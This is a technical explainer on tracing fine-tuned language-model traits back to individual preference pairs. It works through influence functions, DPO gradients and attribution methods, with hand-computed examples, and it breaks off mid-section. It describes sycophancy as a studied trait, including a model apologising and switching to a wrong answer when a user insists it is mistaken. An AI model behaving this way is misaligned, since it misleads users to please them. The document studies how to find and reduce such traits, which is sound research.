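# Tracing a Fine-Tuned Model's Traits to Individual Preference Comparisons

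## What would it mean for one comparison to cause a trait?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. Much of the early work dealt with models that learn from single examples, such as a photograph and its label. Chatbots also learn from comparisons. Late in training, developers tune them on *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The tuned models often pick up habits that nobody asked for, and attribution on preference pairs is the search for the comparisons responsible.

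A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by picking one token after another. Those probabilities depend on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that training sets in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of ordinary text. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses to prompts. The preference stage comes after that. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes this order as near-standard for modern models, though some developers add further stages. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. Anyone with the checkpoints from before and after the preference stage can compare them to see what that stage changed.

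Every stage of training repeats the same small step. The training program measures how badly the model does on a few examples (the loss) and computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Then it shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Like any training example, a preference pair can contribute to a trait only through its gradient at the steps where it is used and the effects of those updates on every later step.

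A gradient has one number for each trained parameter, so a large model's gradients are awkward to store and compare. Researchers therefore often freeze the model's original parameters and train only a small set of added ones, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with an eight-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, which reduced each gradient to 42 million numbers.

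### One pair, two routes

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reproduces an example from the preference data for OLMo 2, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released along with its training data. The prompt asks, in capital letters, whether the model speaks Spanish. The rejected response is "Yes, I can communicate in Spanish. How may I assist you in this language?" The chosen response opens with the same sentence but is 68 words long, compared with 14 for the rejected one. The extra words repeat the offer of help and add an invitation to practice Spanish, but they hardly answer the question any better.

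The dataset's builders sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rather than a person, grade them against a rubric. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and a random one of the others as the rejected response. The label therefore records only that the long answer scored higher, not why. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative, and that both can be wrong.

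The older way to use such a pair is to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to return a numerical score for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on the pairs until it tends to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The gradient from the Spanish pair raises the score of the long reply relative to the short one. The parameters that change might relate to friendliness, offering a next step, or length, and which ones depends on the other pairs in the dataset. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts it toward whatever scores well. The language model is never trained on the Spanish pair directly, so the pair affects it only through the scores. If those scores slightly favor length, the language model can still develop a strong habit of writing long replies, since adding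 words is an easy way to raise the score repeatedly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model itself to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. A frozen copy of the starting model helps keep it from drifting too far. Both responses open with the same sentence about communicating in Spanish, so that sentence's probability cancels out and the model can learn only from what follows. DPO and the reward-model method use the same data, but they differ in the loss and in how many steps separate a pair from the finished assistant.

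In an example from Xiao and Aranguri, the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 responds to "hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The DPO checkpoint responds with the same words, then adds a sentence inviting questions on any specific topic.

### Two traits

That extra sentence is a mild example of the effect of length bias, a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. If a user wants only the name of Australia's capital, a grader with length bias prefers "Canberra" followed by a paragraph on the city's history to "Canberra" alone. The bias can be in the people or models that label the pairs, in the reward model that learns from the labels, or in the language model, which then habitually writes too much. Min and colleagues trace it to a belief among labelers that a wordier answer must be more informative. A long response isn't necessarily a sign of length bias, because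 some questions need long answers.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user asks a factual multiple-choice question and the model answers correctly. The user replies, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake," without offering an argument, and the model apologizes and switches to a wrong answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) use that reply in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They call this behavior sycophantic agreement and treat it separately from sycophantic praise, or flattery.

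A reader can measure a response's length by counting its words, but can't tell whether "you're right" is sycophantic without knowing whether the user was right. This difference matters for finding the causes of the two traits.

### The model that nobody trained

To say that the Spanish pair caused longer greetings is to make a claim about the model the same developers would have produced without it, using the same SFT checkpoint, the same settings, and the other 378,340 pairs. If that model's greetings would be shorter, the pair contributed to the difference. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution in general along these lines, as estimating how the output would change if an example were removed or given a different weight. With comparisons, we can also ask what would happen if the pair stayed but its two responses were swapped. Swapping is a larger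 change than removal because it eliminates the pair's original influence and also trains the model in the opposite direction.

The counterfactual needs a careful definition because two training runs on identical data, with the pairs in a different random order, produce slightly different models. If greetings come out two words shorter after someone deletes the Spanish pair, the deletion may not be the cause. The usual remedy is to define the effect as the difference between the average result of many runs with the example and that of many runs without it. Even then, the effect of one example is hard to detect, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that noise from retraining often hides it.

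If the SFT checkpoint already had the trait, deleting every preference pair would only return the model to that level. Deleting fewer pairs could take it lower only if some of the remaining ones push against the trait. Yang and colleagues argue that sycophancy is usually well established by the end of SFT, before preference training begins, while Blank and colleagues trace sycophantic agreement in one model family largely to the DPO stage. The two groups measure sycophancy differently, and their disagreement affects how much of the trait we should expect to trace to preference pairs.

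Retraining the model to test every comparison is impractical. The OLMo 2 preference data has 378,341 pairs, so removing each in turn would take 378,341 training runs, plus one on the full data for comparison. Relabeling each in turn would take another 378,341 runs. If a run takes ten hours on one machine, the removals alone would take about 3.8 million hours, or roughly 430 years. A thousand machines running continuously would need about five months.

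That allows only one run per pair, which the noise makes nearly worthless. *LoRIF* (2026) gives a better idea of how much training a careful test takes. It tested 50 removals from a set of only 1,024 text sequences on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Using 50 random seeds for the full data and for each removal took 2,550 training runs. Using 50 seeds for every pair in the OLMo 2 data would take almost 19 million. Even that would test pairs only one at a time. If two pairs matter only in combination, there are about 72 billion combinations of two to try.

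Researchers instead estimate each pair's effect with a method that scores every pair without retraining. The top-ranked pairs are the *flagged* pairs. In a *retraining test*, researchers check the method by changing all the flagged pairs at once, training again, and measuring whether the trait has weakened. This takes far less compute than the full experiment, but still enough to limit what they can study. Xiao and Aranguri chose to examine one behavior thoroughly rather than several superficially because every test needed a complete DPO run.

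### Three questions that sound alike

People who call a preference pair "bad" may mean that it is mislabeled, that it pushes the model toward a trait, or that changing it would remove the trait. A pair can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

A pair is mislabeled if a careful reader, applying the standard the developers had in mind, would have picked the other response. Checking this doesn't require training or running a model. Whether the Spanish pair is mislabeled is arguable, because a reader who values warmth might prefer the long reply and one who values directness wouldn't. Many pairs are similarly close and have no correct label.

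A correctly labeled pair can still push a model toward a trait, because the push depends on how training on the pair changes the model. For example, if the chosen response is longer because it covers a step that the rejected one left out, the label is right, but the pair may still teach the model that longer is better. Similarly, if a user states something true and the chosen response correctly agrees, training on the pair might make the model slightly more likely to agree in general. A wrong label on two responses of equal length, on the other hand, may have no effect on the length of the model's responses. The effect of a pair also depends on the model and the training recipe. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes earlier work on selecting preference data for treating quality as a property of the data alone and overlooking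 how the model and training configuration affect whether a pair is useful.

Whether changing one pair would remove the trait depends on the rest of the dataset. If ten thousand pairs push the model toward the trait, each contributes to it, but deleting one leaves 9,999 that still push that way. Changing pairs can also remove a trait that the original pairs didn't cause. For example, relabeling enough pairs might train sycophancy out of a model that picked it up during pre-training. Deleting pairs therefore gives cleaner evidence about causes than relabeling them, even when relabeling is better at removing the trait.

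### A few loud pairs or many faint ones

Whether the top of a ranking is informative depends on how a trait is spread over the data. The same OLMo 2 dataset contains a pair whose prompt asks for an insult in a medieval British style. The chosen response supplies one and the rejected response declines. If a model becomes too willing to comply with nasty requests, pairs like this are a likely cause, and a person reading them would see why. The cause in such a case is concentrated in a limited group of examples, and removing them should remove most of the trait.

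Now suppose that a grader, with everything else equal, picks the longer response 55 times out of 100. Across 378,341 pairs, the longer response then wins about 38,000 more times than it loses, which is plenty for a model to learn from. Nobody can identify which pairs make up that surplus, because each pair is unremarkable on its own and the bias exists only in the proportions. The cause is a *diffuse signal*, an influence spread thinly over much of the dataset.

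A diffuse signal can be harder to see than a lopsided count. When one language model writes all the chosen responses and a weaker one writes all the rejected ones, every pair carries a trace of the general difference between the two writers, which can include habits that none of the responses display. Blank and colleagues argue that sycophantic agreement can spread this way, through pairs that look neutral individually and never show a user pressuring a model to abandon a correct answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and likewise attribute this kind of sycophancy to the aggregate structure of the preference data, not to any single example.

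An attribution method will produce a ranking in either case, because any set of scores can be ranked. If the cause is concentrated, the flagged pairs score much higher than the rest, and a developer can delete them and keep nearly all of the data. If it is diffuse, the top pairs score only slightly higher than those in the middle. Deleting pairs until the trait fades may then sacrifice much of the benefit of the preference stage, and the developer might do better to change how the pairs are made, starting with which models write the responses.

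## How is a comparison's influence on a reward model calculated?

The influence function is one way to score pairs without retraining the model. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. For a reward model, the score estimates how the loss on a set of test comparisons would change if one training pair were given slightly more weight. The score covers only the reward model, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

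### The loss and its gradient

The standard loss for a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Let m be the reward margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The probability that the chosen response wins is

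σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This equals 0.5 when the scores tie, about 0.95 when the margin is 3 and about 0.05 when it is −3. The loss on the pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m)

The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, so a reward score is meaningful only relative to another.

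Training needs the gradient of this loss, which follows from the chain rule. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Dividing by σ(m) for the logarithm and adding the minus sign leaves −(1 − σ(m)) as the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. The margin in turn depends on the model's parameters through two scores, one for each response. Writing ∇r for the list of rates at which a score changes with each parameter, the gradient of the pair is

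g = −(1 − σ(m)) × d, where d = ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)

The first factor, 1 − σ(m), is the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite label, so it is larger when the model fits the pair worse. It is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at −3, so if d is the same size for both, the gradient is about twenty times as large for a pair the model gets confidently wrong as for one it gets confidently right. The second factor, d, is the direction in which the margin grows fastest. It reflects whatever makes the model score the two responses differently, and it would be zero if they were identical. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, and the two minus signs cancel, so the update goes along d and raises the margin.

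### From one pair's weight to an influence score

Suppose a reward model has finished training on n pairs. Its parameters, θ, are at the minimum of the average loss R(θ), where the slope is zero in every direction. Now give pair k a little extra weight, ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

R(θ) + ε × loss of pair k

The minimum moves slightly, and we want to know how fast it moves as ε grows from zero. At the new minimum the slopes must cancel again:

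∇R(θ) + ε g = 0

where g is the gradient of pair k. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε. The first term changes because θ moves, and it changes at the rate H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second term contributes g, plus a piece multiplied by ε that vanishes when ε is zero. So H × dθ/dε + g = 0, and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g

This is the pair's influence on the parameters. To connect it to a trait, we need a target set, a small set of examples that defines the behavior we want to trace. Call the gradient of the loss on the target set t. By the chain rule, the target loss changes at the rate

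influence score = −t · H⁻¹ g

A positive score means that giving the pair more weight raises the target loss. Each pair already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n. Removal should change the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g and the target loss by about −1/n times the score.

The choice of target set determines what the scores measure. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the chosen response is the shorter one. A training pair that raises the loss on those comparisons pushes the reward model toward preferring longer responses. The sign of a score can mean different things in different papers, because some measure the probability of a behavior instead of a loss. In those papers, a positive score means the training example promotes the behavior.

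The Hessian describes how the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. In some directions the loss rises steeply as the parameters leave the minimum, because moving them worsens the fit to many training pairs. In other directions it barely rises. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts a gradient's push on the parameters into the distance they move, and the same push moves them further in a flat direction than in a steep one. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one of them. For example, if most pairs in a dataset differ in length and only a handful differ in their use of emoji, deleting one emoji pair can shift the model noticeably, while deleting one length pair barely changes it, even if the two gradients are equally large.

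Leaving the inverse Hessian out of the formula can reverse the sign of a score. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful when they left out the inverse Hessian, but many of those images were harmful.

### Eight pairs worked by hand

We can check all of this against exact retraining by using a very small reward model. Suppose it has one parameter, w, and its only input is length. Every pair has a longer and a shorter response, and the margin is w if the longer one was chosen and −w if the shorter one was. Of the eight pairs, six are "longer" pairs, in which the label favors the longer response, and two are "shorter" pairs.

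Each longer pair pulls w upward with strength 1 − σ(w), and each shorter pair pulls it downward with strength σ(w). At the minimum these pulls balance, so 6(1 − σ(w)) = 2σ(w), which gives σ(w) = 0.75 and w = ln 3 = 1.099. The model therefore gives the longer response a 75% chance of winning, which matches the share of labels that favor it. In general, w is the logarithm of the ratio of longer pairs to shorter pairs, so we can find the exact result of any retraining by counting the pairs of each kind.

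The second derivative of the loss on a single pair is σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. It is the same for all eight pairs, so the Hessian of the average loss is also 0.1875. The gradient of a longer pair is −0.25, so the influence estimate for removing one is a change in w of (1/8) × (−0.25) / 0.1875 = −0.167. Refitting on the remaining five longer and two shorter pairs gives w = ln(5/2) = 0.916, an actual change of −0.182.

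| Change to the data | Longer and shorter pairs afterwards | Exact change in w | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one longer pair | 5 and 2 | −0.182 | −0.167 |
| Relabel one longer pair | 5 and 3 | −0.588 | −0.667 |
| Remove one shorter pair | 6 and 1 | +0.693 | +0.500 |
| Relabel one shorter pair | 7 and 1 | +0.847 | +0.667 |

The estimates have the right sign and order, but they are off by 8% to 28%. The formula uses the slope and curvature at the old value of w and assumes neither changes as w moves. Removing a pair also removes its contribution to the curvature, which makes the true change larger than the estimate. The curvature also rises as w moves toward zero and falls as it moves away, so the formula overestimates the effect of relabeling a longer pair and substantially underestimates it for the shorter pairs.

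Most of the error comes from removing an eighth of the data at once. With 600 longer and 200 shorter pairs, w is still ln 3, and removing one longer pair changes it by −0.001668, compared with an estimate of −0.001667. But a retraining test deletes many flagged pairs at once. If 100 of the 600 longer pairs are removed, the exact change is again −0.182 and the estimate −0.167. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) add a second-order term because removing a group can move the parameters too far for the first-order formula to be reliable.

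We can also add a target set to the example, consisting of a single comparison in which the chosen response is the shorter one. The gradient of its loss is 0.75, so all six longer pairs have an influence score of −0.75 × (−0.25) / 0.1875 = +1, and a shorter pair has a score of −3. If five of the six longer pairs were labeled correctly and one was a labeler's mistake, we couldn't tell from the scores which one was wrong. This is a small example of the diffuse signal, and a larger dataset wouldn't break the tie unless the pairs also differed in something besides length.

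### Why relabeling and removing give different rankings

In the table, relabeling a longer pair has four times the estimated effect of removing it, but for a shorter pair the ratio is only 4/3. The difference comes from the first factor of the gradient.

Exchanging the two responses changes the margin from m to −m and the direction from d to −d. Since 1 − σ(−m) equals σ(m), the gradient of the relabeled pair is σ(m) × d. The gradient of the original pair was −(1 − σ(m)) × d. Relabeling replaces one with the other, and the difference between them is

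σ(m) × d + (1 − σ(m)) × d = d

The factor that depends on the margin has disappeared. Following the same steps as before, with g replaced by this difference, relabeling changes the parameters by about −(1/n) H⁻¹ d, while removal changes them by about −(1/n)(1 − σ(m)) H⁻¹ d. The estimated effect of relabeling is therefore 1/(1 − σ(m)) times the estimated effect of removal. (Koh and Liang derive the general formula for modifying an example but print −1/n in front of it where +1/n belongs. With their sign, relabeling a longer pair would make the reward model favor length even more.)

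If a reward model gives the chosen response a 99% chance of winning, relabeling that pair has an estimated effect 100 times as large as removing it. Removing the pair does almost nothing because the model has little left to learn from it, but relabeling it adds a pair that the model gets confidently wrong, which has a large effect on the model. If the model gives the chosen response only a 10% chance, the ratio is 1.1, so nearly all of the effect of relabeling comes from removing the existing label.

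The best pairs to remove are therefore not the same as the best pairs to relabel. To rank pairs for relabeling, each influence score has to be divided by 1 − σ(m). This moves confidently fitted pairs, many of which are labeled correctly, toward the extremes of the ranking, so a large predicted effect from relabeling is not evidence that a label is wrong.

### What stands in the way with a language model

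In the eight-pair example, the Hessian was a single number. For the 42 million adapter weights that Min and colleagues trained, it would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, or seven petabytes at four bytes each, which is too large to store or invert in practice.

Inversion would fail in any case, because each pair supplies only one direction, d, and 15,000 pairs can't produce curvature in 42 million independent directions. The loss is nearly flat in the remaining directions, and dividing by a curvature near zero produces enormous or meaningless numbers. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction before inverting. Damping also helps because developers rarely train to the exact minimum, so the slopes that the derivation sets to zero aren't zero, and the loss may even curve downward in some directions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain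 in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that for such models the formula approximates a narrower quantity, the effect of reweighting an example when training also penalizes moving away from the model's current parameters and outputs.

The inverse Hessian in the score −t · H⁻¹ g can multiply either g, the training gradient, or t, the gradient from the target set. Using t takes much less work, because s = H⁻¹ t needs computing only once, and each score is then the negative of the dot product of s and a training gradient. In the eight-pair example, s is 0.75 / 0.1875 = 4, so each score is −4 times a pair's gradient. The main methods differ in how they find s without building the Hessian.

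### Conjugate gradient

Conjugate gradient solves the equation (H + λI) s = t for s in steps, where I is the identity matrix. The solution is the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of s. The algorithm starts from a guess and moves toward that point, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo the progress made along earlier ones. Each step needs only the product of H with one vector. Running backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, twice gives this product without computing H in full, and takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary gradient. An exact solution could take as many steps as there are parameters, but Koh and Liang note that far fewer usually give a good approximation.

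In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) applied this method to a reward model built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained an adapter of about 1.2 million weights on roughly 8,500 comparisons between short summaries, and used 100 held-out pairs as the target set. They set λ to 0.01, solved for s separately for each target pair, and averaged the resulting scores. Because the formula is linear in t, solving once for the average target gradient would give the same averages, up to solver error, with about a hundredth of the solver computation.

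They also estimated each product with the Hessian from 20 randomly drawn pairs, with a new draw each time, because the exact product requires going through the whole training set. But conjugate gradient is guaranteed not to undo earlier progress only if the matrix stays the same from one step to the next. Grosse and colleagues describe it as inherently a full-batch algorithm and say this is why it is less common for neural networks. Researchers often prefer a related method, LiSSA, which works with small random samples. It repeatedly corrects its estimate of s and can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

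### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues avoid iteration by fitting a simplified curvature matrix that is easy to invert. Their method, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), ignores interactions between layers, so it can treat each layer separately. A layer multiplies M inputs by an M × P grid of weights to produce P outputs. For a single token, the gradient for each weight is the product of one input and one output gradient. If inputs and output gradients vary independently, the layer's curvature matrix factors into two small ones, an M × M matrix for the inputs and a P × P matrix for the output gradients. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the large one.

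A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries. The two factors have only about 16.8 million entries each.

The independence assumption is crude, so EK-FAC corrects for it. The two small matrices define a set of independent directions in the space of the layer's weights. EK-FAC goes back to the data and measures the average squared gradient along each direction, which it uses as the curvature. To compute s, it expresses t in these directions, divides each component by the corresponding curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, storing the directions and curvatures takes three times as much memory as the weights. Fitting takes a lot of compute, but it happens once per model and the result can be reused for every later target set.

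Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to pre-trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights. A reward model's gradient for a pair would be further from the single product that the factoring assumes, because it is the difference between two sums over tokens, one for each response. The correction step would still capture the difference between the two sums along the directions it measures, because it uses whole gradients.

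### DataInf and compressed gradients

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, replace the Hessian with G, the average over training examples of each gradient multiplied by itself. (For a gradient g, this product is the matrix ggᵀ, whose entries are the products of every two entries of g.) They then swap two operations. Instead of averaging the matrices and inverting the result, they invert each example's matrix and average the inverses:

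(G + λI)⁻¹ ≈ average over pairs i of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each matrix on the right has a known inverse, given by a standard identity, the Sherman-Morrison formula. Substituting it in leaves nothing but dot products between gradients. For a single layer, the score of pair k becomes

(1/λ) × [ average over i of (t · gᵢ)(gᵢ · gₖ) / (λ + gᵢ · gᵢ) − t · gₖ ]

and the scores of the layers add up to the total. The last term is a plain comparison of gradients with no curvature at all. The average corrects it for the directions that other pairs also occupy. Where exact inversion takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters in a layer, DataInf's grows in proportion to it.

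Swapping the order of averaging and inverting introduces error. For example, the average of the inverses of 1 and 4 is 0.625, while the inverse of their average is 0.4. In the eight-pair example, with λ set by the rule Kwon and colleagues use (a tenth of the average squared gradient entry), the swap gives an inverse of 9.7 instead of the correct 4.8. With one parameter, this inflates every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but with many parameters the distortion differs between directions, so the ranking can change. Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for small adapters.

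Min and colleagues calculated their reward-model scores with DataInf, and storage was the bottleneck. The gradient of one pair takes 160 megabytes, so 100,000 pairs would take 15.6 terabytes. Without room to store the gradients, DataInf has to compute each one at least twice, once to build the average in the formula and once to score the pair against that average.

They therefore compress each gradient to 256 kilobytes with OPORP (one permutation, one random projection). It shuffles the gradient's 42 million numbers, multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random, divides them into 65,536 equal bins of about 640 numbers, and keeps only the sum of each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same signs. When we take the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of matching numbers are unchanged because both numbers were multiplied by the same sign. Products of different numbers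 in the same bin have random signs and tend to cancel, so the result approximates the dot product of the full gradients. DataInf needs only dot products, so it can run on the compressed gradients.

With 1,000 target pairs and 100,000 training pairs, DataInf took 28.8 hours. The compressed version took 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients, or about 0.4 seconds per pair, and another 92 seconds to compute the scores. The compressed gradients fit in 24.4 gigabytes. They can be reused to trace other traits of the same reward model, so compression saves more time on the second trait. Tracing sycophancy after length, for example, requires only the gradients for the new target pairs and another minute or two of scoring. In the sycophancy experiment, the compressed and uncompressed scores had a correlation of 0.93. This correlation measures the error from compression, not how far DataInf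 is from the exact influence.

### How the substitute curvature treats mislabeled pairs

DataInf's G changes how much each preference pair counts toward the curvature. The second derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so a pair contributes σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) × ddᵀ to the Hessian. (A neural network's Hessian has a further term from the curvature of the reward function, which both EK-FAC and DataInf drop.) DataInf instead uses the outer product of the pair's gradient with itself, which is (1 − σ(m))² × ddᵀ. Its weight on the pair is therefore e⁻ᵐ times the weight from the second derivative.

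| Margin m | True curvature weight | Weight from the actual gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (confidently right) | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −3 (confidently wrong) | 0.045 | 0.907 |

The true weight depends on how certain the reward model is and is the same whichever response is labeled as chosen. The substitute weight is twenty times too large for a pair that the model gets confidently wrong and twenty times too small for one that it gets confidently right. Mislabeled pairs often fall into the first group, because a model trained on mostly correct labels tends to disagree with wrong ones.

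Statisticians justify the substitute with an identity that holds on average when the labels are drawn from the model's own probabilities, which a dataset's labels are not. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show that the two matrices agree at the minimum only if the model can represent the process that generated the labels and has enough data. They consider this unlikely in practice. The eight-pair example meets the condition because one parameter is enough to reproduce a 75% rate, so both calculations give a total curvature of 1.5. But the two pairs where the shorter response was preferred supply a quarter of the true total and three quarters of the substitute.

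A single outlier can make the substitute differ greatly from the true curvature. For example, in a set of twelve pairs, the chosen response is longer by one unit in ten pairs, shorter by one unit in the eleventh, and shorter by three units in the twelfth, which is probably mislabeled. The best w is ln 2, or 0.693. The true curvature is 3.33, while the substitute is 8.67, of which 7.11 comes from the twelfth pair. Removing that pair raises w by 1.61, but the influence estimate of this increase is 0.80 with the true curvature and 0.31 with the substitute.

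In this one-parameter model, the substitute shrinks every pair's score by the same factor, so the suspicious pair keeps its place in the ranking. In a model with millions of parameters, the ranking can change. A badly fitted pair, the kind an auditor most wants to find, adds its excess curvature mainly along its own direction, d, so inverting the matrix reduces its score more than the scores of other pairs.

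DataInf partly avoids this problem because of the same swap that makes it inexact. It divides each pair's matrix by λ + gᵢ · gᵢ before averaging, and the damping rule makes λ tiny in comparison. In a layer with a million parameters, λ is about one ten-millionth of the average gᵢ · gᵢ. The size of each gradient therefore almost cancels, along with the factor (1 − σ(m))², and a single pair can reduce its own score by a fraction of at most 1/n. However, the correction for curvature is also weak, and an undecided pair counts about as much in it as a confidently fitted one. If the gradients point in many different directions, DataInf's ranking will be close to one that ignores curvature. If a large share of the pairs have gradients that point the same way, as they might with length, the correction lowers their scores by up to that share.

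Methods that invert the whole matrix can avoid the distortion with little extra computation. EK-FAC draws labels from the model's own probabilities when it measures curvature, and Kunstner and colleagues point out that one such draw per example takes no more computation than using the real label. For a reward model, this means drawing the recorded label with probability σ(m) and the opposite label otherwise. The expected weight is σ(m)(1 − σ(m))² + (1 − σ(m))σ(m)², which simplifies to σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), the true curvature weight. Sampling is unnecessary because there are only two possible labels. Multiplying each pair's matrix ggᵀ by eᵐ before averaging gives this same weight, and the margin m is already available from training.

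## How does the calculation change for direct preference optimization?

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. For a response y to a given prompt, the implicit reward is

r(y) = β × (log π(y) − log π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference, and 0.1 is a common choice. The margin and the loss are then

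u = r(chosen) − r(rejected), loss = −log σ(u)

The reference model's parameters never change, so its terms drop out when we take the gradient:

g = −β(1 − σ(u)) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

This is the reward model's gradient with m replaced by u, and d replaced by β times the difference in log-probability gradients. The algebra for removal and relabeling therefore still applies.

The reference drops out of the gradient's direction but still affects its size through u. Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives the 14-word reply in the Spanish pair a log-probability of −20 and the 68-word reply −90. Longer responses are usually less probable because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Without the reference, u would be 0.1 × (−90 + 20) = −7, and training would treat the pair as one that the model gets badly wrong. With the reference, u starts at zero and measures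 only what training has changed.

Every pair has a margin of zero at the start of DPO, so the factor 1 − σ(u) is 0.5 for all of them. The margin therefore doesn't help distinguish mislabeled pairs from correct ones in influence scores computed at the SFT checkpoint. Relabeling a pair also has exactly twice the estimated effect of removing it, so ranking pairs by either effect gives the same order until the margins diverge during training.

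DPO also allows a more direct target. The target set can consist of replies that the language model itself might write, such as an apology for a correct answer, whereas a reward model needs responses to score. Each preference pair's score then estimates how that pair changes the probability of such a reply.

### Long responses get large gradients

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is a sum with one term per token. A reward model instead returns a single number, however long the response is.

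In the Spanish pair, the shared opening sentence cancels out, leaving 62 words in the chosen response and 8 in the rejected one. If each word's gradient has length 1 and the directions are unrelated, the combined gradient has length about √70, or 8.4. For a pair of 300-word responses with nothing in common, it is about √600, or 24.5. If the words' gradients point in similar directions, the length grows faster with word count. An influence score is proportional to the length of the gradient, so a long pair can outrank a short one whose gradient is better aligned with the target.

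This effect is partly real, since a larger gradient does move the parameters further under plain gradient descent. But it makes length bias harder to trace. Long pairs will be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking for almost any target, so finding many long responses among the flagged pairs is weak evidence that those pairs caused the model to write at length.

Dividing each response's gradient by its number of tokens can overcorrect for length. If the summed gradient grows with the square root of the length, the average shrinks by the same factor, and short responses end up with the large gradients. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *LESS* when choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is an average over tokens. The scores heavily favored short examples, and training on the selected data gave markedly worse models. They switched to cosine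 similarity, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes of both gradients so that only their directions count. This makes cosine similarity a sensible choice for DPO, where the scores favor long responses instead, but their supervised fine-tuning results don't test it there.

Cosine similarity also has a drawback. Dividing a gradient by its length cancels β(1 − σ(u)), a factor that helps identify the pairs that influenced the model most. Without it, a pair the model has already learned gets the same score as one it still gets wrong, provided the two gradients point the same way.

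### Adding up the steps instead of inverting the Hessian

The influence function describes a model at the minimum of its loss. A DPO run typically makes only two or three passes through the data and stops well short of that minimum. A minimum may not even exist. If a large model can fit every pair, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, and the parameters never converge.

First-order methods avoid the assumption by following the training run itself. The best known is TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and three colleagues published in 2020. One step of plain gradient descent on a pair changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. The target loss therefore changes by about −η(t · g), where t is again the gradient of the target loss. Adding this up over the steps that use the pair gives

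score = −Σ η (t · g)

In practice, researchers compute the two gradients at a few saved checkpoints, not at every step. Xia and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, so in their work a positive score means the example lowers the target loss. The formula has no Hessian, and at a single checkpoint it gives the same ranking as an influence function with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian.

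The eight-pair example shows when each approach works. Let w be the margin of a DPO model, which starts at zero. At each step, w changes by one eighth of the sum of the eight pairs' pulls. We can repeat the run without the pull of one longer pair and compare the true change in w with the two estimates.

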